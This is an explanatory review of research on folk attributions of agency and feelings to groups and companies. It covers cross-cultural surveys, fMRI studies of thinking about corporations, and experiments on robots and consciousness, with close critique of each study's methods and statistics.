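Morris, Menon and Ames argue in *Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency* that people judge one another using implicit theories of agency they acquire from their culture. On this view, Americans think of agency mainly as a property of individuals. People in other cultures may think of it mainly as a property of groups, or of non-human actors such as deities or fate.

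Tanya Menon and colleagues had looked for this difference in 1999, partly by examining newspaper reports of "rogue traders", employees whose unauthorized deals cost their firms huge sums. According to *Culture, essentialism, and agency* (Kashima, Kashima and colleagues, 2005), a US newspaper referred to the trader more often than to the organization, and a Japanese newspaper did the reverse.

Menon and colleagues also gave American and Hong Kong students a story in which one member's behaviour had bad consequences for the group. The Americans consistently blamed the individual more than the group. In two of the experiments, the Hong Kong students blamed them equally. Chiu and colleagues (2000) ran similar experiments in which Hong Kong students blamed the group more.

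These studies show that cultures differ in where people look for the cause of a problem, but not that they differ in whether people think groups have minds. A student who blames a team for a troubled member's behaviour may only mean that the teammates should have helped. A news report's mention of a bank is even weaker evidence that the writer thinks the bank has a mind. *Distributing cognition* (Huebner, 2008) describes the newspaper study as an analysis of headlines that ascribe intentional states, but Menon and colleagues counted references to the trader and the organization, whatever the newspapers said about them.

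The results of newspaper comparisons may also depend on the topic. *News reporting in the West and the East* (2004) compared the New York Times with the Yomiuri Shimbun on a related question, whether reporters explain behaviour by a person's character or by the circumstances. The American paper was more likely to cite character in reports of adult crime, but the two papers did not differ in their coverage of youth crime or media scandals.

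### Persons, families and societies

Kashima and colleagues asked whether people everywhere see an individual as a more real entity than a group. They divided this perceived realness, called entitativity, into two parts. Essentialism is the belief that something has a deep and unchanging nature, and agency is the capacity to think, want and intend. The participants were 882 students from eight places, and each answered questions about only one of four things: an individual, a family, a group of friends or a society. A bilingual researcher translated the questions into each sample's main language, and a translation back into English served as a check.

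Students from all eight places tended to essentialize individuals more than groups. They rated, from 0 to 100, how likely someone who had behaved warmly once was to do so again. For groups, they rated how likely a different member was to behave warmly too. The averages were 60 for an individual, 50 for a family, 47 for friends and 44 for a society. This measure favours individuals because it compares one person's consistency with the resemblance between two people. Questions about whether a person's or group's basic characteristics can change avoid this problem. Students again saw individuals as the most fixed, but only slightly (3.5 on a five-point scale, against 3.2 for society), and this pattern did not vary reliably between cultures.

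Kashima and colleagues measured agency by having students rate how normal it sounds to apply verbs such as "planned", "wanted" and "decided" to each kind of entity, from 1 ("somewhat odd") to 5 ("perfectly normal"). The last column of the table shows the average for an individual minus the average for society.

| Students from | Individual | Family | Friends | Society | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
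| Australia | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| UK | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| USA | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Belgium | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Germany | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Hong Kong | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Korea | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

In all five Western samples, students rated society as having reliably less agency than an individual. In the three East Asian samples, the average ratings for individuals, families, friends and society did not differ reliably. Western students rated families about as high as individuals, and they did the same for friends, except in Germany. The cultural difference therefore mostly concerns whole societies, which are much less organized than companies. Kashima and colleagues did not ask about companies, but they suggest that East Asians may see more agency in working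 groups than in individuals.

In 2010 the philosophers Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian cited these results as showing that East Asians are much readier than Westerners to treat a group as an agent, but on average American students rated society higher (3.8) than Hong Kong students did (3.5). The gap between the ratings of individuals and societies was smaller in East Asia than in the English-speaking countries because East Asian students rated individuals much lower, not because they rated societies higher. People in different places may also use a rating scale differently, so Kashima and colleagues compare the four kinds of entity only within each culture. They conclude that East Asian students distinguish less between individuals and groups, and that collectivism in this sense is not a belief that groups are more real than people.

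Even this difference is modest. Cultural differences in how people rated the four entities accounted for about 4% of the otherwise unexplained variation. Hong Kong is also a doubtful example of the East Asian pattern, since its difference of 0.4 is close to Britain's 0.5. Only about 26 Hong Kong students rated each entity, and their answers to the agency questions were not very consistent with one another. Their reliability score was 0.51 out of a maximum of 1, while every other sample scored above 0.7. Ratings this noisy could easily hide a real difference between individuals and society.

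Kashima and colleagues concede that the ratings may reflect how people use their language more than what they think exists. In Japanese, for example, speakers usually mark another person's wants and feelings as something they have observed or heard about, so a flat statement that someone wants something can sound slightly wrong. This would lower Japanese students' ratings of sentences about individuals and narrow the gap between individuals and groups, even if Japanese and American students had identical views about groups.

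### American and Hong Kong students on group minds

In *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?* (2010), Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian compared how Americans and students at the Chinese University of Hong Kong judged sentences ascribing mental states to groups and to individuals. The sentences were of the kind that Knobe and Prinz had used. They used the results to challenge a philosophical argument that relies on the intuition that a nation could not be conscious.

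Students in Hong Kong, like Americans, accepted sentences about a group's beliefs and intentions more readily than sentences about its feelings. But according to Huebner's dissertation, Americans were considerably more willing to ascribe mental states to individuals than to groups, while the Hong Kong students showed no similar difference. According to another early description of the data, this difference was smaller in Hong Kong. Both accounts could be true, since a small difference may not be statistically significant.

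Which description is right affects how the ratings should be interpreted. If the Hong Kong students showed no average gap between groups and individuals, there are two possible explanations. They may have rated groups and individuals alike on every kind of state. Since they found sentences about a group's feelings less natural than sentences about its beliefs, they would then have rated sentences about a *person* the same way, and the cause would probably be the wording of the sentences, not a view about groups. Or they may have rated groups above individuals on beliefs and below them on feelings, so that the two differences cancelled out in the average. They would then still have been treating groups as less able to feel than people. If the gap was only smaller, neither explanation is needed.

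The gap between ratings of sentences about people and companies can narrow because the company ratings are higher or because the person ratings are lower. Suppose Americans rate the naturalness of a sentence about a person 6 out of 7 and the matching sentence about a company 3. Hong Kong students who rated them 6 and 5 would be readier to ascribe the state to a company. If they rated them 4 and 3 instead, the gap would be just as small, but they would find the company sentence no more natural than Americans do. The difference between Hong Kong and the United States in Kashima and colleagues' results looks more like the second case.

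Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian conclude that the intuition that there is nothing it is like to be a collectivity is "to some extent, culturally specific". Their conclusion is about feelings, whereas Huebner's summary in the dissertation is about mental states in general. The results support the conclusion only if the gap between how readily people ascribe feelings to groups and to individuals is smaller in Hong Kong. A smaller gap for beliefs and intentions would fit the earlier research on agency, but it would not show whether people think a company could be in pain.

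The choice of participants and language makes the comparison harder to interpret. According to *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, all the questionnaires were in English, and the Hong Kong students were taking English-speaking courses. Using the same sentences in both places avoids translation problems, but participants in the two places may still have understood them differently. People reading a second language may be less sure which sentences are idiomatic and so give more answers near the middle of the scale. That would bring ratings of groups and individuals closer together, though it should also have weakened the asymmetry.

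The survey could instead underestimate the cultural difference. Students who choose courses in English at a university in an international business centre may know American habits of thought better than most people in Hong Kong do, and reading in English may bring those habits to mind.

A comparison of two places also can't show that individualism or collectivism is responsible for a difference between them. American and Hong Kong students differ in many other ways, including how much business news they read and how familiar they are with this sort of questionnaire. Kashima and colleagues' design was better in this respect, because a pattern that appears in Japan and Korea but not in Belgium or Germany is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one campus.

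Participants could easily have been thinking of a group's members. One test sentence read "Destiny's Child is feeling insecure after its poor performance last night", and a reader who accepts it may be picturing the pop trio's three singers feeling insecure. If students in Hong Kong did this more often than Americans, they would rate groups more like individuals even if both had the same view of group minds. The sentence also supplies context, which raised ratings of groups in Arico's experiment.

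### Why a difference in agency may not extend to feelings

A person in Hong Kong may hold a bank responsible for a trader's losses, and believe that it has its own aims and makes its own decisions, without believing that it feels hurt by the losses.

Kashima and colleagues provide some evidence that people distinguish between ascribing feelings to a group and ascribing thoughts, wants and intentions to it. They drew on the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade's account of everyday psychology, in which emotion interacts with believing, wanting and intending but is often seen as separate from them. Three of their nine verb phrases were about feelings: "enjoyed", "feared" and "felt a pain". The other six were about thinking, wanting and intending. Ratings of the three feeling phrases were only weakly related to the agency dimension, with loadings of 0.37, 0.15 and 0.29, compared with 0.46 to 0.65 for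 the other six. So a student who found it normal to say that a family planned something was not especially likely to find it normal to say that the family feared something. The reliability figures for the agency scale cover only the six non-feeling verbs, and Kashima and colleagues describe the cultural difference in terms of thinking, wanting and intending, so it is not evidence that cultures differ in how readily they ascribe feelings to groups.

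Kashima and colleagues suggest that students in all eight places attributed an underlying essence to individuals because people everywhere naturally pay attention to the human body. If people think companies can't feel pain because companies have no bodies, people in Seoul have the same reason to think so as people in Washington.

People may ascribe some emotions to a group when they see it as an agent. Those who readily ascribe goals to a firm might also accept that it is angry when something frustrates those goals. Cultures that differ in how readily they ascribe goals to firms could then also differ on corporate anger and regret, but agree on corporate pain. Averaging over all phenomenal states would hide this pattern, so comparing emotions with bodily sensations in each culture would be more informative.

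Direct comparisons of this kind are still rare. The ratings that Tanibe and colleagues collected in Tokyo cover both agency and experience, but they include no second culture. Other research on culture and collective emotion concerns how well people read the emotions of many individuals at once. Singapore Management University describes a study in which a psychologist, Hong, and collaborators tested 98 white American students and 79 students from mainland China who were studying in Hong Kong. The researchers expected the Chinese students to recognize patterns of emotional reactions in a group more accurately, because they would pay more attention to the whole scene. But someone could see at a glance that most people in a crowd are afraid without believing that the crowd has any fear of its own.

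## Brain imaging of people thinking about companies

Surveys record people's answers but not the thinking behind them. As Adrianna Jenkins points out in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, people who say that a committee wants something may be using different mental processes than they use to understand individuals. Several research teams have scanned people's brains to find out.

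### What a brain scan measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the activity of brain cells indirectly, by detecting the oxygen-rich blood found in active parts of the brain. Yoon, Gutchess and colleagues (2006) explain in *A Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Study of Neural Dissociations* that the scanner sends out radio pulses and picks up echoes from water molecules, and that researchers tune it to detect this blood. The scanner records the signal about every two seconds in 25,000 to 50,000 small cubes called voxels, each usually 3 to 5 millimetres wide.

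Researchers can learn little about what someone is thinking from a single scan, so they compare the signal during one task with the signal during another. Their conclusions depend on how well they match the two tasks. A scan contains so many voxels that a few will differ by chance between almost any two tasks. One common safeguard is to examine only a few regions, chosen in advance.

Psychologists call reasoning about others' thoughts theory of mind, or mentalizing, and usually look for it in a small set of brain regions: the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead; the temporo-parietal junction, above and behind each ear; and the precuneus, between the two halves of the brain, towards the back. According to Jenkins and colleagues, the right temporo-parietal junction responds strongly to stories about someone's beliefs but only weakly to stories about someone's appearance,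 hunger or tiredness. The medial prefrontal cortex is more sensitive to whose mind people are thinking about. It responds most when they think about themselves or someone close to them, and less when they think about people they see as less than human.

The position of these regions varies from person to person, so researchers often find them with a separate task, called a localizer. Contreras, Schirmer and colleagues (2013) give an example in *Common Brain Regions with Distinct Patterns of Neural Responses during Mentalizing*. In one story, Jenny puts her chocolate in a cupboard and goes outside, and Alan moves it to the fridge. The question is where Jenny expects to find it. In the matching story, someone photographs an apple on a tree, and the wind blows the apple down before the film is developed. The question is where the photograph shows the apple. Both questions are about an outdated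 record of the world, but only in Jenny's story is that record in someone's mind. Researchers locate the region in each participant's brain by finding the voxels that respond more to stories like Jenny's than to stories like the one about the photograph.

The localizer stories are about individuals, so this method identifies regions by their response to people. Researchers can then test whether the same voxels respond to companies.

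### George Hailwood and United Food Corp.

For the imaging part of their 2014 paper, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 19 people with an average age of 21. The participants read 180 short statements, 60 each about individuals, companies and things without minds. The statements came in matched versions. One set began by saying there was little real data on farm production, then continued with either "George Hailwood was sure that rutabaga production was going down", the same words with "United Food Corp." in place of Hailwood, or a version in which "the statistics showed" the decline. Nobody read more than one version of a statement.

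The table compares responses in the regions that the localizer identified. Cohen's d is the average difference divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. The localizer identified the medial prefrontal region in 17 of the 19 participants.

| Region | Individuals against statistics and the like | Companies against statistics and the like | Individuals against companies |
|---|---|---|---|
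| Medial prefrontal cortex | t(16) = 2.28, d = 0.57 | t(16) = 2.22, d = 0.55 | t(16) = 0.69, p = 0.50 |
| Right temporo-parietal junction | t(18) = 2.43, d = 0.57 | t(18) = 2.39, d = 0.56 | t(18) = 0.09, p = 0.93 |
| Precuneus | t(18) = 5.99, d = 1.41 | t(18) = 6.32, d = 1.49 | t(18) = 1.51, p = 0.15 |

All three regions responded more to companies than to things without minds, and no region's response differed reliably between companies and individuals. This is fairly good evidence against the view that corporate beliefs are just a figure of speech, at least if that means a dead metaphor like "the statistics showed". If people understood "United Food Corp. was sure" in the same way, these regions should have responded about equally to both phrases.

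The word "sure" probably doesn't explain the result by itself. Jenkins and colleagues cite research in which words about mental states alone did not activate the right temporo-parietal junction, while cartoons without words did.

Jenkins and colleagues searched the whole brain and did find differences between individuals and companies, but not in regions that researchers usually associate with social thinking. Thinking about individuals produced more activity in parts of the right frontal and left parietal lobes, for example, and thinking about companies produced more in the right fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. The researchers did not correct for the number of voxels they tested, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

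After each set of statements, participants predicted what Hailwood or United Food Corp. would do. For example, if the asparagus might be contaminated with bacteria, would Hailwood (or the company) recall all of it or cover up the incident? These questions contained no words for mental states. Average activity across the three regions was above its resting level for both individuals (d = 0.65) and companies (d = 0.51), again with no reliable difference between them.

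This is much weaker evidence than the first task, though Jenkins and colleagues describe it as a replication. They compared the predictions only with rest, when participants had nothing to do, and not with predictions about something mindless, such as whether the asparagus would rot, so we can't tell how much of the activity came from thinking about minds and how much from answering a question. The comparison with rest is still some evidence, because the medial prefrontal cortex is quite active at rest and, as Yoon and colleagues explain, usually becomes less active when people think about objects.

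The right temporo-parietal junction, which Jenkins and colleagues consider especially informative, was no more active during the predictions than at rest. Its signal averaged 0.004% below the resting level for individuals and 0.019% below for companies. The region hardly responded to either, so the similarity between the two results is not meaningful evidence that it processes companies and people alike.

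### What 19 people can show

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two things are the same, especially in a small study. By a standard calculation, a within-person comparison of 19 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect size (d) is at least about 0.68, or about 0.72 for the 17 people with an identified medial prefrontal region.

These are large differences by the standards of this experiment. In the right temporo-parietal junction, even the contrast between a person's beliefs and agricultural statistics had a d of only 0.57. If companies produced only half as much extra activity there as people did, the true difference between them would be about 0.29, and the study would have had roughly a one in five chance of detecting it.

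This comparison is only approximate, because d depends on how much a difference varies between participants. Responses to Hailwood may be more closely correlated with responses to United Food Corp. than with responses to statistics, in which case the study was more sensitive than these figures suggest. Still, a t of 0.09 means only that the average difference in this sample was tiny. The 95% confidence interval for d runs from about −0.46 to 0.50, so a moderate difference in either direction remains possible.

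The experiment is therefore evidence that sentences about companies engage these regions, and the evidence is strongest for the precuneus. It does not show that these sentences engage the regions as much as sentences about people do.

### Groups in photographs

Contreras and colleagues compared tasks that differed more from each other and used a more sensitive analysis, but their groups were not companies. They showed 25 people photographs of groups of 3 to 180 people. A blue border surrounded either the whole group or one member, and participants judged how much the group would enjoy a long car ride together or how much the member would enjoy one alone. For comparison, they judged how well the group would stay afloat in a life raft, or the member in a pair of inflatable armbands.

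Questions about enjoyment produced more activity than questions about floating, and did so in much the same brain regions whether the blue border was around a group or one person. The responses to groups and individuals were about equally strong, although one part of the medial prefrontal cortex responded slightly more to groups (p = 0.08).

Contreras and colleagues then scanned 14 more people to find out whether the pattern of activity within each region differed between groups and individuals. Two tasks can produce the same average activity in a region but activate different voxels. The researchers split each person's data into odd and even runs. If a region responds differently to groups and individuals, its pattern for groups in the odd runs should resemble its pattern for groups in the even runs more than its pattern for individuals.

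Patterns of activity in parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and neighbouring cortex, the left temporo-parietal junction and the left temporal lobe distinguished groups from individuals. When the researchers divided the photographs into two arbitrary sets instead, activity patterns in these regions didn't distinguish the sets. Average activity in the same regions didn't differ between groups and individuals, so an ordinary comparison would have missed the difference.

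Jenkins and colleagues compared only average activity in the three regions. National Law Review's *Corporations as a Person*, an article advising trial lawyers, quotes them as concluding that the pattern of activation for companies was "completely indistinguishable" from the one for individuals. This is too strong, since they had not analysed patterns as Contreras and colleagues did. However, Contreras and colleagues found different patterns only in regions other than the right temporo-parietal junction, though with 14 participants they could easily have missed some differences.

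The different patterns don't necessarily mean that people think of a group as having a mind of its own. Whether a group would enjoy a long drive together depends on how its members get along, a question that doesn't arise for someone travelling alone. Contreras and colleagues argue that participants weren't simply thinking of one representative member whenever they judged a group, because the patterns would then have matched. But participants could have been thinking of several members and how they would treat one another. The groups in the photographs were collections of people with no procedure for making decisions, so the study doesn't show how people think about a group agent.

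### Gardening companies and soft drinks

Plitt, Savjani and Eagleman (2015), in *Are corporations people too?*, scanned participants' brains while they read about good, bad and neutral actions by people and companies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are Corporations People, Too?* gives the number of participants as 42, while other accounts give 40. Fradera (2015), in *Do corporations, like people, have moral rights and responsibilities?*, describes an example in which either a freelance gardener or a gardening company charges an invalid for work that nobody did. A direct comparison found no significant differences in brain activity between reading about people and reading about companies, and both activated part of the medial prefrontal cortex more than reading descriptions of objects did.

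Plitt and colleagues conclude that "corporations are neurally represented as social beings rather than inanimate objects". Their comparison with objects only weakly supports this. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The neuroscience of corporations* (2015), describes the control texts as Wikipedia descriptions of randomly chosen nouns. Unlike a story about a fraud, an encyclopedia entry has no plot, no victim and nothing to disapprove of, besides lacking a social being. A story about a faulty machine that overcharges an invalid would have been a better control.

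The story about the gardening company also makes it easy to think of people. Someone must have sent the bill, and a reader who is angry with the company may be thinking of that person.

Plitt and colleagues found that people responded somewhat more negatively to companies. When participants chose the emotion that best described their reaction to each story, they reported stronger negative emotions about bad actions by companies than by individuals, and stronger positive emotions about good actions by individuals than by companies. In the scans, part of the temporal lobe responded differently to good and bad actions, and its response to a company's neutral actions looked more like its response to bad ones. These findings don't conflict with the claim that people understand companies and individuals in the same way, since people can dislike someone without thinking that he has less of a mind.

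An earlier experiment by Yoon and colleagues, also with 19 participants, found a clear difference between people and brands. Participants judged whether adjectives described themselves, a famous person such as the newsreader Peter Jennings, or a brand such as Sprite or Harley-Davidson. The medial prefrontal cortex was more active when they judged people, while a region in the left frontal lobe that researchers associate with objects was more active when they judged brands.

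So describing something with words normally used for people isn't enough to make the medial prefrontal cortex respond as it does to a person. This slightly strengthens the case that participants who read about United Food Corp. were responding to more than the vocabulary. But the two studies are hard to compare, partly because Sprite is a drink, and people don't expect a drink to have opinions. Half of the judgments about people were also about the participants themselves, and this region is particularly sensitive to judgments about oneself.

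### From a shared region to a shared process

Even if companies and individuals activated exactly the same brain regions, people might still think about them in different ways. The argument for a shared process infers what people are thinking from which regions are active, which neuroscientists call a reverse inference. It holds that because the regions active when people think about someone's beliefs are also active when they read about companies, people must be thinking about the companies' beliefs. This inference is only as good as the evidence that those regions do nothing else.

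These regions may not be so specialized. The psychologist Jason Mitchell, a co-author of the study that used photographs, argued in 2008 that activity in the right temporo-parietal junction is not selective for theory of mind. Jenkins and colleagues also mention that parts of the network become active when people imagine the past or the future.

The matched sentences rule out some alternative explanations. Every version mentions rutabagas, so imagining a field of them can't explain the difference between the versions. But readers may also have wondered how far to trust a confident claim based on little data, and they could wonder this about any source of opinion, whether or not they thought it had a mind.

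*A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* gives a more recent reason for caution. The study used brain scans to predict how people adapted their mentalizing, and patterns from the whole brain gave much better predictions than patterns from social regions alone. Of the individual regions, only the left anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex allowed predictions better than chance, and neither is among the three that Jenkins and colleagues examined. The task was different, so the result doesn't refute their interpretation, but it suggests that average activity in one region is a poor guide to what someone is doing.

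Researchers have better methods for testing whether two kinds of thinking share a process. *Hierarchical systems in the default mode network* (Christian and Nastase, 2026) compared patterns of brain activity when people reasoned about their own minds and about another person's. Upper parts of the medial prefrontal cortex carried information about both kinds of reasoning, while lower parts carried information only about people's reasoning about their own minds. A similar study could include companies, and might show that some parts of the region respond to any mind and others only to human ones.

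Another method relies on the fact that a brain region usually responds less to information it has just processed. Delplanque, Heleven and Van Overwalle (2019), in *Neural representations of Groups and Stereotypes using fMRI repetition suppression*, had 39 people read pairs of sentences, such as one about a police officer giving a ticket and then one about a police officer making an arrest. Repeating the group unexpectedly reduced activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, near the precuneus. In a similar experiment, if reading about Hailwood's belief reduced a region's response to United Food Corp.'s belief more than reading about the statistics did, that would suggest that the region handles both beliefs in the same way.

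Disrupting activity in a brain region would be an even more direct test. In research that Jenkins and colleagues cite, magnetic pulses to the right temporo-parietal junction made people rely less on an individual's beliefs when judging that person's actions. If the same pulses also made people rely less on a company's beliefs when judging its actions, that would be strong evidence that the two judgments have something in common.

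Newer imaging research on groups has mostly addressed other questions. Delplanque and colleagues studied social categories such as police officers and teenagers. Vijayakumar, Hartstra and colleagues studied how people predict one person's choices from what others in the same group tend to choose (*Neural mechanisms of predicting individual preferences based on group membership*, 2020). Such categories are collections of individuals, so these results add little to what we know about companies.

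### Thinking about the people at the company

The distributive reading could also explain why thinking about companies activates the same brain regions as thinking about individuals. If "United Food Corp. was sure" makes people think of the managers, then people are reasoning about human minds, and the regions should respond as they do for individuals. Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely because the sentences about companies mentioned no individuals, participants in their questionnaire study distinguished a group's mental states from its members', and other research found that people who see more mind in a group see less in its members.

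None of these reasons is very strong. Unlike the stories in the questionnaire, the sentences people read in the scanner gave them no reason to separate the company from its members. The trade-off between groups and members is also only partial.

The design of the scanning experiment may even have encouraged participants to think of a particular person. Each run had a single theme, so the statements about United Food Corp. were mixed in random order with statements about George Hailwood and food production. Participants then predicted whether Hailwood would recall all the contaminated asparagus, which sounds like a decision for the head of a food company. Some may well have concluded that Hailwood ran United Food Corp. and thought of him when they read what the company was sure of. That would make the two conditions similar for a reason unrelated to group minds. Using a person and a company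 from unrelated industries in each run would have reduced the problem.

### Scans and feelings

The imaging results don't test the asymmetry, because none of the experiments compared ascribing beliefs to a company with ascribing feelings to it. Jenkins and colleagues' sentences were mostly about what someone thought or was sure of, and people readily ascribe such states to companies. Contreras and colleagues did ask about enjoyment, but only for groups of people in photographs. Participants in the study by Plitt and colleagues reported their own emotions, not a company's.

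The regions Jenkins and colleagues chose would also be unsuitable for studying some feelings. The right temporo-parietal junction responds little to stories about hunger or tiredness, even in people. According to the review *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias*, stories about physical pain activate the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, while stories about emotional pain activate the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporo-parietal junction. An experiment on the asymmetry would therefore need to examine both sets of regions while people read about Hailwood and United Food Corp. being sure of something, humiliated and in physical pain.

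Even then, a weak response to the company's pain would be as ambiguous as the low ratings of the sentence about Acme's pain.

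## Why people deny feelings to groups: tests with robots, gods and magical objects

People may deny that a company can feel pain because it has no body, because it consists of other people, or because it never cries out. Experiments on companies can hardly separate these reasons, because a company differs from a person in all three ways. A robot, a god or an enchanted chair differs in only some of these ways, so people's answers about them help show which differences matter.

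### Six explanations

Researchers have offered at least six explanations for why people deny feelings to groups, and experiments could contradict each one.

- People think that only a living body can feel. They should then deny feelings to robots, gods and furniture too, whatever these do.
- People think that something made of other minds can't have feelings of its own, as Knobe and Prinz suggested. They should then have no objection to a robot with feelings.
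- People expect anything with feelings to behave in certain ways, and a company can't laugh or wince. Sytsma and Machery proposed this, and it implies that a robot that laughs and winces at the right moments should count as having feelings.
- Companies lack the eyes, movements and reactions that lead people to see something as an agent. A robot with a face should then do better than one without.
- The companies in most experiments have businesslike members and aims, as Tang and Gray argued. A warm-hearted charity should then score much higher.
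- Sentences about groups sound odd without context, as Arico found. A few more words, or a whole story, should then remove most of the oddness.

Several of these explanations could be true together. For example, if people deny feelings to a robot, which isn't made up of other minds, then being made up of other minds can't be the only reason people deny feelings to something. It could still be one reason they deny them to a company. Experiments on robots and gods can therefore show more easily that an explanation is incomplete than that it plays no part. An explanation might also hold for some feelings, such as pain, but not for others, such as pride.

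### The agency model

Arico, Fiala and colleagues proposed the most detailed account of how people come to ascribe feelings, the agency model, in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness* (2011). In this model, a simple cue, such as eyes, a distinctive way of moving, or behaviour that responds to others, leads a person to classify a thing as an agent quickly and automatically. This classification inclines the person to ascribe all kinds of mental states to it, including conscious ones such as pain. Slower, deliberate reasoning can then override the inclination, as when someone reflects that a triangle in a film has no mind.

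"Agent" has a narrower meaning here than in "group agent". A company can make decisions under its own rules and still have none of the cues that set off the quick process.

The agency model developed from research on babies. According to *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, the psychologist Susan Johnson proposed that much the same cues lead infants to classify something as an agent, and then to follow its gaze, imitate it and expect it to have goals. The agency model adds ascribing consciousness to these responses.

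Arico and colleagues tested the model by timing people's answers. According to Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, participants saw pictures of insects, plants, vehicles and moving natural objects, among other things, and judged as quickly as possible whether each could feel pain, happiness or anger. On this model, an insect's eyes and movements incline people to say yes, and overcoming that inclination takes time. People should therefore be slower to deny that an ant feels pain than to deny that a lorry does.

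Participants were slow to deny feelings to insects, and they ascribed feelings to insects more often than to plants, vehicles or moving natural objects. But they were also slow to deny feelings to plants, which have no eyes and don't visibly react to anyone. Plants and insects are alive and vehicles are not, so the reaction times fit the idea that people associate feeling with living bodies at least as well as they fit the agency model. The slow denials could also come from ordinary doubt. Many people don't know whether insects feel pain, and would hesitate over the question even if nobody showed them a picture.

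The model also doesn't explain why people ascribe beliefs to companies more readily than feelings. According to the model, seeing something as an agent inclines people to ascribe both to it. If Acme lacks the necessary cues, people should be equally slow to ascribe either, yet they readily accept that it believes its profits will rise. A defender of the model could reply that people ascribe beliefs to companies by deliberate reasoning. That may well be right, but then something about that reasoning has to explain why people ascribe the belief and not pain, and Acme's lack of eyes explains little of the difference.

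Arico has considered one solution, which is that people might have a separate mental category for group agents that inclines them to ascribe fewer kinds of mental states, and no feelings. He prefers not to assume such a category, because the word "feeling" made no difference in his experiment. But that experiment hardly compared feelings with beliefs, so it gives little reason to reject the category. A version of the speeded task that included companies would be more useful. If people denied that Acme feels pain as fast as they denied that a lorry does, but agreed just as fast that Acme has plans, they would seem to already have a category for things that plan and don't feel.

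### Agency on reflection

The agency model is about snap judgments. Björnsson and Shepherd wanted to know whether a being's agency also affects people's considered views about its consciousness. They described a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human being. Some participants read that its mechanisms were deterministic, so the same inputs would always produce the same behaviour, and others read that it could behave differently each time. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the machine probably has a conscious mental life.

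| What participants read | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2.54 |
| Not deterministic | 4.17 |
| Deterministic, question leaves out conscious decisions | 2.71 |
| Not deterministic, question leaves out conscious decisions | 3.98 |
| Scientists can predict and steer it | 3.22 |
| Scientists can't predict or steer it | 3.72 |

Determinism made a large difference, even when the question mentioned only seeing colours and having emotions. Predictability made no reliable difference (p = 0.29). In a third experiment, with 300 participants, determinism also affected judgments of free will, deliberate choice and moral responsibility. Björnsson and Shepherd found some evidence that it affects judgments of consciousness by changing these other judgments.

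The machine looked and behaved the same in every version, so neither its body nor its behaviour fully explains people's answers. But this more sophisticated kind of agency can't be enough to make people ascribe feelings either, because they say that boards choose deliberately and deserve blame for their choices, yet still find the idea of corporate pain absurd.

People may also stop seeing something as an agent once they understand it as a mechanism. Adleberg argues in *The Thought Experiments Are Rigged* that many philosophical examples about consciousness have this effect, because readers learn how a system works before they are asked whether it is conscious. Thinking of a company as a set of forms and reporting lines may have a similar effect. The only evidence on companies is thin and doesn't favour the idea. When Sytsma and Machery's stockbroker explained how Acme's departments produced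 its depression, the rating was about two points higher than for a bare sentence about Acme getting depressed, but the stockbroker had also redefined the word.

### Human bodies with processors, robots with brains

In experiments published in 2010, Huebner tested whether people care about a being's body or what is inside it. Each participant read about one of four beings, which had either a human or a robot body and either a human brain or a computer processor. In one experiment, 95 participants answered questions about a belief and about pain. In the other, 109 participants judged whether the being believes that triangles have three sides and whether it feels happy when it gets what it wants.

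Neither the body nor the brain made a reliable difference to the answers about beliefs. The table shows the answers about feelings. Each p value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if participants had chosen at random between agreeing, disagreeing and doing neither.

| Being | Feels pain | Feels happy |
|---|---|---|
| Human body, human brain | Most agreed (p < 0.001) | Most agreed (p < 0.001) |
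| Human body, processor | Divided (p = 0.47) | Divided (p = 0.51) |
| Robot body, human brain | Divided (p = 0.84) | Most agreed (p = 0.024) |
| Robot body, processor | Leaned towards disagreeing (p = 0.059) | Divided (p = 0.41) |

For pain, the body and the brain both seem to matter. The ordinary human was rated reliably higher than each of the other three beings, which didn't differ reliably from one another. For happiness, the brain seems to matter more, since the ordinary human was rated reliably higher than the two beings with processors but not reliably higher than the robot with a brain.

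Knobe, writing in Scientific American, presents the robot as a second case of the asymmetry. He overstates the result when he says that people accept that the robot has beliefs but are not willing to say that it feels happy. At most 11 of the 28 people who answered about the complete robot's happiness can have disagreed that it feels happy, because Huebner's statistics fit only one division of the answers (11, 11 and 6). The experiments also do not show that the body and brain matter more for feelings than for beliefs, because the direct tests of that difference were not significant (p = 0.13 for pain and p = 0.16 for happiness).

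People were much more willing to accept that Huebner's robot felt happy than that Acme did in Knobe and Prinz's study. The comparison is rough, since the scales and stories differed and the robot acted exactly like a human being. Still, if people denied feelings to companies only because companies lack a living body, they should have been just as reluctant to ascribe happiness to the robot. Some other feature of companies seems to matter, perhaps that they don't behave like people or that they are made up of people.

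In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose (2018) asked people about robots made of silicon and steel that were disposed to behave exactly like familiar living things. People largely denied that the robots would have the sensations they ascribed to the living things. This is a serious problem for a purely behavioural explanation of how people ascribe sensations. Huebner mentions that when another researcher asked people why a simple robot couldn't feel pain, they tended to say it was metal, mechanical or non-biological.

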